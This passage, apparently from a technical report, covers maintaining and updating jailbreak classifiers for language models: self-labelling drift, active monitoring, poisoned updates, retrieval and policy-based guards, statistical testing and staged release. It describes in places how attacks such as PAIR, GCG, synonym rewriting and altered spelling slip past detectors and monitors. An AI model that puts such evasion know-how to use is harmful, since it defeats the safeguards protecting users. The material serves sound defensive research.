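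However, a classifier's initial errors can grow from round to round. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which the loss doubles every two rounds, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a loss of 0.1% could reach 50% within 20 rounds. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much better bound under weaker assumptions. The continuous detector went through about 40 weekly rounds without such a decline, so the changes in its data were evidently far from the worst case.

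Kumar and colleagues also tested their theory by predicting the gender of American high-school students from their portraits. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period but 75% accurate on photographs from around 1970. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training through the decades in between raised it to 84%.

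In another test, the researchers slowly increased the share of late photographs in the data, and gradual self-training didn't help. A new jailbreak may spread this way. Its share of traffic can grow slowly from 0.01% to 1%, but even its first example may be far from anything in the training data. In JailbreaksOverTime, new jailbreaks probably resembled earlier ones, since all were written to work with any request and many reused stock phrases. A search for these phrases found about a quarter of the jailbreaks taken from JailbreakHub.

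### Testing whether a suspected jailbreak works

For attacks that differ too much from earlier ones, Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of comparing its wording with known attacks. It needs no training and has three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the system continues only if the answer appears harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases.
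3. The system inserts ten known harmful requests into the remaining text, one at a time, and sends the results to a small language model.

Each of the ten requests is for a different type of harm, and the model normally refuses all of them. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Ten harmful answers of the same type count only once, because some long prompts lead the model to repeat its original answer instead of responding to the inserted request.

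On JailbreaksOverTime, active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of those it missed had failed against the model. The continuous detector caught 99.8% at the same false positive rate.

The order reversed on attacks that neither method had encountered before. AutoDAN and GCG are two published methods for generating jailbreaks by computer. The table covers only the prompts that produced harmful answers, about three quarters of the total:

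| Attack | Continuous detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

Piet and colleagues didn't test these attacks in weekly traffic, but if the attacks had appeared there, the continuous detector would have labelled about nine in ten of them benign and trained on those wrong labels. Active monitoring also missed many of them, mostly because its second step had trouble separating the request from text that was partly nonsense.

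Active monitoring can also catch ordinary jailbreaks that self-labelling misses. Of the attacks the continuous detector missed, 57% produced harmful answers, and active monitoring caught 75% of those. But at a miss rate of 0.2%, the detector missed only about seven attacks, so the 75% is probably three out of four. When the researchers let active monitoring relabel everything the detector had passed, the detection rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. In live traffic, where attacks are rare, this relabelling would add far more false alarms than detected attacks.

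They suggest using active monitoring to show possible new attacks to analysts, who can add confirmed ones to the training set. The method takes a fair amount of computation. When Mistral answered the WildChat queries, the moderation tool flagged about 6% of the answers. Running ten tests on each flagged answer would require an average of 0.6 extra answers per ordinary query, though a model that refuses more reliably would need fewer. Active monitoring runs after the model has answered, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them. It can't recognise a jailbreak that works for only one request.

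### What the 2023 results leave open

JailbreaksOverTime covers manually written jailbreaks that fit into one message and work with many requests. Attacks spread over several messages, or written for a single purpose, may change differently. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who tests new versions until one gets past the detector could cause the kind of sudden change that self-labelling handles worst.

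The task is also easier because almost all the attacks come from jailbreak websites and forums, while the benign prompts come from WildChat. A classifier can label many prompts correctly just by recognising the source. This helps self-labelling in particular, because its labels stay accurate as long as the sources still differ.

Jailbreaks also make up about 17% of the collection. With a detection rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would label about 3,890 jailbreaks and 20 benign prompts as harmful, and 99.5% of those labels would be correct. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same classifier would flag about 100 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts in a million. Only 9% of its harmful labels would then be correct, and the next classifier would train on harmful examples that included ten times as many false alarms as attacks.

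*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how this problem affected DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that trained on its own labels. DroidEvolver had looked successful, but a later study using realistic proportions of malware and harmless apps found that its performance suddenly collapsed. In this kind of failure, which researchers call self-poisoning, the model trains on its own mistakes, becomes more confident in them and makes more of the same kind.

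### False positives that build up

Alam and colleagues compared several self-training methods on five malware collections. The table shows results for four detectors based on random forests, which combine many decision trees. APIGraph contains Android apps from several years, and EMBER contains Windows programs from 2018:

| Detector | APIGraph: F1 | False positive rate | Missed | EMBER: F1 | False positive rate | Missed |
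|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 46.8 | 0.3% | 66.9% | 86.3 | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Adaptive Random Forest, own labels | 61.1 | 5.3% | 25.0% | 69.7 | 91.8% | 1.8% |
| ADAPT, own labels | 67.2 | 0.3% | 46.0% | 86.2 | 3.6% | 21.7% |
| Retrained on true labels | 78.9 | 0.2% | 31.8% | 87.1 | 3.4% | 20.4% |

On EMBER, Adaptive Random Forest ended up flagging nearly everything. On APIGraph, it caught far more malware and its F1 rose, but its false positive rate also rose about fifteenfold. Few operators of a safety classifier would accept that increase. Its own labels may not be the only cause, because it also does not use the original training data.

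ADAPT keeps the original human-labelled data and uses only labels that pass a confidence threshold, with separate thresholds for malware and harmless programs. Malware changes faster, so classifiers tend to be less confident about it, and a single high threshold would leave out much of the new malware. Each threshold τ moves towards μ, the average confidence for that class:

new τ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

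With λ = 0.5, a malware threshold of 0.9 falls to 0.85 if average confidence is 0.8. ADAPT also trains on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes its confidence a better guide to whether a label is right.

On APIGraph, this version of ADAPT closed about two thirds of the F1 gap between never updating and retraining on true labels, without raising the false positive rate, but it made no difference on EMBER. The malware results suggest that the perfect match between self-labels and human labels in JailbreaksOverTime is unusual. *MORPH* (2024) notes that even very confident predictions can be wrong, and combines self-training with a small number of human labels.

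Small increases in false positives are hard to notice from one version to the next. If each weekly round raised the false positive rate by a tenth of its value, a rate of 0.1% would grow to 0.11% after one week and to 14% after a year. On a test set of 10,000 benign prompts, false alarms would rise from 10 to 11 in the first week. A team is more likely to notice the trend if it also compares each version with a fixed older one, using benign prompts that people have labelled.

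### Blocked prompts without a true label

A classifier's decisions also affect which mistakes anyone can discover. A monitor can examine the answer to a prompt that was wrongly let through, but a wrongly blocked prompt gets no answer, and the user may leave. Active monitoring starts from harmful answers, so it can't correct wrongful blocks.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted cases can take it arbitrarily far from the solution it would reach with all the labels. In the paper's example, the loss on accepted cases keeps falling as the model's parameter becomes more extreme, so training pushes the parameter to the limit of its allowed range.

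*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to give every case some chance of acceptance and divide each labelled case's loss by its probability of getting a label. Letting suspected attacks through at random would be a bad idea where the potential harm is serious. But unlike banks, safety teams can usually label a case they rejected, because a reviewer can judge a blocked prompt by reading it. If a team blocks 100,000 prompts and reviews a random 500, each reviewed prompt represents 200 blocked ones. Finding 50 benign prompts in the sample would imply that the team had wrongly blocked about 10,000. The team could then give each of the 50 a weight of 200 in training, or collect more examples of the same kind.

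This review also helps when benign use changes. Suppose a new writing tool makes its users' harmless prompts look like an old attack style. If the classifier blocks most of these prompts and then trains on its own labels, it learns to block the rest, and users may stop sending them. The false positive rate on the remaining traffic could even fall.

### Detecting drift without labels

Labels often arrive too late to show that a classifier has become less accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. It compares the most recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

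D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 30% of earlier scores but only 10% of recent ones are at or below 0.02, D is at least 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when D is larger than almost all the values measured on unchanged traffic.

Across 800 runs with four classifiers, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes without a false alarm in a matching stream of unchanged traffic. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect a change. But the test streams switched at a single point from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far larger change than a new attack style would normally cause. One condition, called "temporal", used public jailbreaks that were not sorted by date.

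This kind of monitor is more useful for noticing broad changes in benign traffic than for finding a rare attack. By the formula, a new style that makes up 1% of traffic can shift the distribution of scores by at most 0.01 if nothing else changes. Two random samples of 100 scores from the same traffic differ by about 0.19 or more in one comparison out of 20. Even with 10,000 scores in each sample, that figure is 0.019. For one classifier, false alarms became 5.4 times as common when Leong tested it on a more varied mix of benign traffic, so operators should set the alarm level using their own traffic.

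An update to the underlying model can also make a classifier drift. A probe reads another model's activations, and a new version of that model may represent the same prompt differently. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that small model updates can break classifiers built on a model's internal representations without any obvious sign. It recommends retraining the classifiers after every model update and not relying on their confidence to reveal a failure.

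A detector that flags prompts far from the training data, like the one Yang and colleagues use, can catch an attack that the classifier labels benign. In Sangfor's system, each update recalculates the distances so that a newly learned threat no longer counts as new. If a system added self-labelled prompts to the training data, a missed attack would soon look familiar, and the detector would stop flagging it. Giving the detector a separate reference set that contains only human-checked examples avoids this.

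### Poisoned updates

Updating a classifier on user prompts gives users some influence over the next version. Attackers can use this influence to poison the training data by planting misleading examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning the rapid-response method of Peng and colleagues can make a classifier block harmless prompts or miss attacks.

Ming and colleagues require staff to confirm each new threat before an update starts, partly to make poisoning harder. Staff check the initial examples, but language models write and check the roughly 4,000 that follow. A reviewer could also read a random sample of the generated examples. If 2% of them are visibly wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still miss examples that look normal individually and do damage only as a group.

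A team can also limit how much any one account or customer contributes to an update. This protects against accidental bias too, as with the 100,000 flagged instances from one customer that ABP Live reported. If the team records where each example came from, it can later remove examples from a suspicious source and undo the update like any other faulty one.

The human-labelled training examples and the test set should stay outside the automatic process. If the classifier also labels its own test data, a poisoned version can get a perfect score because its predictions are compared with its own labels.

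## Updating a classifier without changing its weights

Even a fast retraining run leaves a gap in which attackers can keep using a new jailbreak. Sangfor, for example, needs about 16 hours per update. In the meantime, a team can change the system's verdicts without any training, in four ways:

| Method | What the team adds | What happens to a new input | How to undo a mistake | What gets through |
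|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A text pattern | The system blocks it if the pattern matches | Delete the pattern | Rewording or respelling outside the pattern |
| Examples in the prompt | A few labelled cases | The classifier processes the cases along with the input | Remove the case | Variants that the model doesn't connect with the cases |
| Retrieval | Labelled cases in a searchable store | The system looks up the most similar cases and uses them for the verdict | Delete the case | Variants that the search doesn't match to a stored case |
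| Written policy | A new or changed passage of the policy | The classifier applies the policy to the input | Restore the old text | Attacks that the policy doesn't cover or the classifier can't decipher |

### Rules that match known patterns

A rule takes minutes to write and almost no time to run, and it works alongside any classifier, but attackers can easily avoid it. Peng and colleagues' regex defence did much worse on variants of the attack styles than on the original styles.

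A broader pattern catches more variants but also more harmless text. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on predictive text in which long blocklists prevented more harm than neural classifiers but also suppressed more text unnecessarily.

False alarms also add up across rules, because the system blocks an input if any rule matches. If a rule matches none of 10,000 benign test prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Fifty such rules could wrongly block up to 1.5% of benign traffic. Giving each rule an expiry date makes the team check whether the rule is still needed.

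### Labelled examples in the prompt

If the classifier is a language model that follows instructions, a team can put labelled examples in its prompt. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on YouTube videos, with harms ranging from hate to clickbait. Language models such as GPT-4o-Mini classified each video from its title. Even without examples, they did better than two commercial services, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. Adding as few as eight examples improved the results further, and the models then beat two older few-shot methods given the same number of examples.

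The commercial services were easy to beat on some of these harms, since Perspective scores toxicity and clickbait titles are rarely toxic. The method also needed more than eight labels, because it chose the eight examples in each prompt from a larger labelled pool, selecting ones that covered the video's content and putting the most relevant last. A team with only eight cases of a new attack can't select examples this way.

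Each example also makes the prompt longer, so eight examples of 300 tokens add 2,400 tokens to every check. If the examples stay the same and come first in the prompt, the system can process them once and reuse the results from its KV cache, but it has to process new examples each time if they are chosen separately for each input.

Safety Context Retrieval gives the examples to the protected model instead of a classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, found that even a very small set of examples of safe behaviour in response to a particular jailbreak made a model much more resistant to it. They then built a system that retrieves suitable examples for each prompt, and report that it outperformed other defences on established and newer jailbreaks. However, the method produces no score, so operators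 have no threshold to adjust and reviewers get no flags. It also relies on the model the attacker is trying to jailbreak.

Indirect evidence favours a separate classifier. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared putting a policy in an AI agent's own prompt with using a trained guard. The attack success rate was 40 to 44% lower with the guard, which also rejected fewer harmless actions. The test used rules about software tools, not examples of jailbreaks.

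### Retrieving the most similar cases

A store of labelled examples can hold far more than a prompt, because the system looks up only a few for each input. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) describes an early version of this approach, called LAGONN. It turns a text into a vector, finds the nearest labelled training example, and extends the text with that example's label and distance. A small classifier then labels the extended text.

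Bates and Gurevych increased the training data from 100 to 1,000 examples in ten steps. The table gives average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, for the most unbalanced of their four label mixes. SetFit is the same classifier without the neighbour's label and distance:

| Method | Insincere questions: 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Amazon reviews: 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
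|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 24.1 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 42.3 |
| LAGONN | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| Vote of the three nearest examples | 6.8 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 18.4 |

The neighbour's label helped on the insincere questions, but on the reviews it helped only at first, and results varied widely between random samples. With balanced labels, it changed the scores in these comparisons by about two points at most. Voting among the three nearest examples did badly throughout, probably because two of the three are rarely positive when positives are scarce. A neighbour's label therefore works better as extra information for a classifier than as the final decision. LAGONN still retrains its small final classifier at each step, so it is only a partial substitute for training.

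Class-RAG, a classifier developed at Meta, can adapt without retraining. It stores examples of safe and unsafe prompts in separate sections, and each example has a label and a short explanation. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest examples from each section and gives them to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model was already trained to use retrieved examples, so a new example can affect its verdicts as soon as it is in the index. Chen, Shen and colleagues say updating the system this way takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

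They trained Class-RAG on one collection of prompts for image generators and tested it on another, I2P++. With only old examples in the store, its AUPRC was 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples from the validation sets of I2P++ and another collection, Unsafe Diffusion, raised it to 0.791. The next table averages over the original prompts and eight ways of altering their spelling or spacing:

| New examples in the store | 0 | 212 | 425 | 850 | 1,691 |
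|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUPRC | 0.235 | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples brought 60% of the gain. But the researchers had chosen them from clusters covering both validation sets, and a team's first 212 examples of a new attack would probably be less varied. The average was 0.303 with no retrieved examples, which was better than with only old ones, so irrelevant examples can be worse than none.

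Altered spelling remained a weakness. With the full store, AUPRC was 0.843 for prompts in capitals, but 0.549 for prompts with lookalike characters and 0.318 for prompts with punctuation inserted into words. Altered text can cause the search to retrieve the wrong examples.

The improvement on I2P++ may also be due in large part to where its prompts come from. All the unsafe prompts come from one dataset, and all the safe ones are image captions from another, so a retrieved example from the same source as the prompt almost reveals the correct label. This would not happen with a new jailbreak and its benign counterparts.

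### A store that refreshes itself

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates the collection of examples. Its three stores hold about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, 900 answers to successful jailbreaks, and summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. The system regularly searches for new public datasets, ranks them by likes and downloads, and summarises new papers.

The system first compares an incoming prompt with the most similar stored prompts. If the match is weak, a language model checks the prompt against the summaries. Prompts that pass go to the protected model, and the system compares that model's answer with the stored answers. If this last check catches an attack, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the store.

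GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. The comparison isn't like for like, because GuardrailAgent had a false positive rate of 1.6%, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The stores also already contained prompts or papers for several of the tested attack families. GuardrailAgent caught only 76% of attacks from PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, even though the stores held both PAIR prompts and a summary of the PAIR paper.

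Chang and colleagues tested the feedback loop alone by starting without outside material. Detection of attack prompts rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. The classifier needed only a few examples to detect attacks built on a fixed template, but PAIR and a similar method remained difficult to detect. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, it would take about 900,000 conversations to encounter 90.

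The loop can learn only from misses that the answer check catches. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the full system's prompt checks missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The other 84.1% would never enter the store, so the system would keep missing the kinds of attack that get past both checks.

Automatic collection can also bring in mislabelled examples. GuardrailAgent blocked a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because it resembled a stored example that was labelled a jailbreak but was itself a request for a travel itinerary. Popularity on a dataset website doesn't reveal such errors, so a person should check new entries before the system uses them to block anything.

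Chang and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds each, until the similarity search no longer matched them. This worked for 232 prompts, but the paper summaries caught most of those, and only 20 led to harmful answers. Using both checks clearly helped, but the attack targeted only the similarity search. A real attacker could keep changing the prompt until it passed both.

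The checks add 6.8 seconds before an answer and 3.6 seconds after it, and cost about $0.009 per query, or $9,000 per million. This delay and expense are hard to justify for ordinary chat but may be acceptable for reviewing a small number of suspicious conversations.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text and produce a verdict with their reasoning. They are based on an internal system, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can update the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

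Editing the classifier's written policy suits new kinds of harmful content. For the gambling requests at Sangfor, a team could add a passage that says which help is prohibited and permits general discussion. It could also correct excessive blocking of role play by stating that role play alone is not a violation. But a policy passage about a new encoding helps little if the model can't decode the text.

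Some guard models don't follow a policy placed in their prompt, and whether a guard can adapt this way without retraining depends on its earlier training. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that guards trained on fixed labels often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to those labels. Its remedy is to train on different sets of rules and recalculate the correct label for each set.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models gave the right verdict on all of several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for the smaller model's original version. This is a strict measure, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would score only 48% if its errors were independent.

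Later tests of the smaller model give conflicting results. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.78 over eight datasets, below the 0.84 of WildGuard, a conventional guard model. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports a score of 90.5 on different tasks, just ahead of the 90.3 for AdaGuard itself, a policy-following model with 4 billion parameters. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, OpenAI measured an F1 of 0.799, while Suleymanov and colleagues measured 0.32 on a sample of 270. The cause is unclear because their sample and instructions differed from OpenAI's, but a policy that defines toxicity differently from the test labels could produce such a gap.

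Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested what happens as policies become more complicated. The models had to identify exactly which rules a conversation violated. The policies had 16 independent rules on average at the easiest level and about 29 at the next, where some rules created exceptions or extra conditions. The hardest level used invented concepts. The table gives the share of conversations with every rule right:

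| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

A classifier that only has to block or allow could do better, since it can reach the right verdict while citing the wrong rule. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a good reason to keep policies short and avoid exceptions that refer to other rules. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, partly because the researchers had already put the relevant context with each rule. But it takes about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

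Reading a policy and reasoning about it takes time, even for a single check. *LPG* (2026) tries to reduce this time by replacing much of the written reasoning with compressed internal steps. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the answer has gone out, and in some fields it uses small trained classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Selecting content with small classifiers also limits what a policy edit can fix, because attacks they miss never reach Safety Reasoner.

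### Stopgap or replacement

All four methods need someone to notice the attack first. A rule or a stored example usually requires an observed case, while a policy passage can be written from a description. GuardrailAgent's paper summaries could also cover an attack before anyone tries it on the service, if researchers have already published it.

Storing more examples is easy, but old entries can start to conflict with new ones. If a team blocks a kind of question in March and permits it in June, adding safe examples may not be enough to change the verdicts. When Chen, Shen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's store, over 99% of the safe test prompts became "unsafe", but only 12% of the unsafe ones became "safe". Some resistance to relabelling harmful prompts is welcome, but this result suggests that the team should delete the March entries rather than try to outweigh them with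 new ones. To find those entries, the team needs to record each entry's date, source and policy version.

The evidence for permanently replacing retraining with these methods is weak. The Class-RAG and GuardrailAgent evaluations compare an updated store with classifiers that weren't updated, not with classifiers retrained on the same examples. Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning the guard with putting rules and examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning worked best. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A policy-based classifier makes most sense as a lasting solution where rules change often, labels are scarce and a delay is acceptable.

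When a new jailbreak appears, a team can add a narrow rule or a few stored examples within hours and use the same cases to prepare the next training run. Once the retrained classifier is ready, the team can switch off these temporary entries and test the classifier on variants of the jailbreak that it didn't train on. If the classifier catches them, the team can delete the temporary entries. Testing only the stored cases would prove little, because the classifier may have memorised them.

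## Testing and releasing an update

Even if an updated classifier catches the new attack, it may have got worse at something else, and one overall score can hide that. A team therefore needs five separate test sets:

| Test set | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Unseen examples of the new style | The classifier hasn't learned the attack |
| Altered variants of the new style | It has learned a template or particular wording |
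| Older attacks, scored source by source | It has forgotten something |
| Ordinary benign traffic | Users in general will see more refusals |
| Benign inputs that resemble the attack | It treats the form or topic as a sign of harm |

For the first set, splitting the examples at random isn't enough, because prompts by the same author tend to resemble each other. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training.

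Examples also no longer count as unseen once a team has used them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true detection rate of 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 30 attacks, there is a 60% chance that at least one version catches 28 or more. The team should choose between versions using one set of attacks and keep another for the final test.

Someone who didn't write the synthetic training examples should write the altered variants. Otherwise, the examples and variants may reflect the same assumptions about how the attack works. Good results on the variants are still only weak evidence that the classifier will catch the next attack style, as Fomin's tests on held-out datasets showed.

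Tests on older attacks need a separate score for each source because an average can hide a large drop on one of them. If detection falls from 95% to 55% on one of 20 equally large sources, the average drops by only two points. Sangfor's SESG applies its five-point limit to each earlier threat separately for this reason.

A sample of ordinary traffic contains too few harmless prompts that resemble the attack to show whether a classifier wrongly blocks them. If one benign prompt in 10,000 has the same form as the attack, a classifier that blocks all such prompts adds only about one false alarm per 10,000 prompts. Cunningham's team set a probe and two separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

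The team should run the final tests on the complete system, because testing the classifier alone would miss bugs like the one that let Anthropic's early system keep sending text after the classifier had raised a flag.

### Resetting the threshold

Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold can mean something different in the new version. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Threshold | New attacks caught | False positive rate |
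|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 70% | 0.1% |
| New, same threshold | 0.50 | 90% | 0.4% |
| New, threshold reset | 0.80 | 68% | 0.1% |

At an equal false positive rate, the new version catches slightly fewer attacks than the old one. It seems 20 points better when both use the same threshold, but it also blocks four times as many harmless prompts at that threshold.

To compare two versions of a classifier, a team sets each threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same benign prompts, then measures the share of attacks each version detects. It should also check the false positive rate on a second benign sample, because it chose the thresholds to produce the target rate on the first. With 10,000 prompts and a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate can easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. With 100,000 prompts, the range narrows to 0.08%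 to 0.12%.

The benign prompts should come from the operator's own traffic. Cunningham's team set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### What a small test can prove

If a classifier misses a share p of attacks, its chance of catching all of n independent test attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

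p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A classifier that catches 30 out of 30 attacks could therefore still miss up to 9.5% of them in use. The limit rises quickly if there are any misses in the test:

| Test attacks | Upper limit, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks with no misses, 473 with one miss or 628 with two. Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the shortest test by catching all 299 attacks. The team should set the number of attacks and permitted misses beforehand, because adding attacks until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

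The formula also assumes that each attack is an independent trial, which synthetic examples are not. Statisticians correct for similar examples with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. For 300 prompts from ten templates, with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. Even a perfect score would then leave room for a miss rate of roughly 15%. Collecting attacks from more authors and templates helps more than generating another thousand prompts from the same ten.

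False positives are hard to measure because they are rare, even though benign prompts are plentiful. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 benign prompts contains about ten errors, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. If the old version raises 10 false alarms and the new one raises 15, the difference may well be due to chance.

Running both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because the team can ignore prompts where the versions agree. Suppose eight of those false alarms come from both versions, two from the old version alone and seven from the new version alone. If the two versions were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 20 to 70, which would be very unlikely to arise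 by chance.

### Running the new version silently

Test sets can't include everything that users send, so the next step is a shadow deployment. The new version scores live traffic alongside the old one, but only the old one can block requests. The team records how often the new version would have blocked a request and how much delay and computation it adds.

Most of the useful information is in the disagreements. Suppose that in a million conversations the old version flags 1,000 and the new one 1,200, with 800 in common. Reviewers need to read only the 600 conversations that one version flagged and the other didn't:

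| Flagged by | Conversations | Attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version only | 400 | 30 | 370 |
| Old version only | 200 | 10 | 190 |

The new version catches 20 more attacks and raises 180 more false alarms. Both numbers are exact for this traffic if the reviewers judge correctly, even though nobody has read the other 999,400 conversations. But a shadow run can't measure the detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks both versions missed. It also can't show how attackers will respond to the new version, which doesn't block anything during the run.

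### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version takes over blocking for a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and the team increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The team should assign each account to one version, because if the system chose a version at random for each request, an attacker could repeat a prompt until it reached the weaker one.

The first stage of a release reveals large errors much sooner than small ones. If a system handles a million conversations a day, a stage covering 1% of them includes 10,000, and a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate raises about ten false alarms a day. If the update has raised that rate to 1%, there will be about a hundred on the first day. Detecting a rise to 0.15% with 80% probability takes around 36,000 conversations, or about four days.

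During an active attack, a slow release leaves most of the service exposed. The team could instead run both the old and new versions on every request and block it if either version flags it. The old version can then catch attacks that the new one has forgotten how to detect while the team finishes its tests. The combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two rates, so two versions at 0.1% would wrongly block up to 0.2% of benign requests.

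Rolling back an update means returning to the previous version of the classifier, so the team has to save that version's weights, threshold, rules and policy text. For a probe, the team also has to save the version of the language model whose activations it was trained on. Rolling back reopens the gap that the update closed, so the team should keep any temporary rules or stored examples ready to switch on again.

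It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. If 10 false alarms a day are normal, 20 would be a reasonable threshold for an automatic alert, because a day with 20 or more happens by chance less than once in nine months. Missed attacks are harder to count, so a person has to judge how serious a confirmed miss is.

### A production design at Anthropic

Cunningham's team combined a cheap first check with a stronger second one to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two results as log odds:

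final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The first check, a probe, can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. In tests on stored jailbreaks, combining the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. But an attack that the probe scores below the first threshold never reaches the second check.

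Most of the reduction in compute comes from using a first check that needs almost none. If running the second classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, an earlier two-stage system used an average of about 0.43 units per exchange, because its first classifier took about 0.33 units on all traffic and sent 10% of it to the second. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for an average of about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

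They ran the new system silently on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares it with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Relative cost | Flagged or refused, live traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
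|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system clearly improves on compute, using about 40 times less than the exchange classifier alone. The improvement in refusal rate is less clear. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but Cunningham's own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

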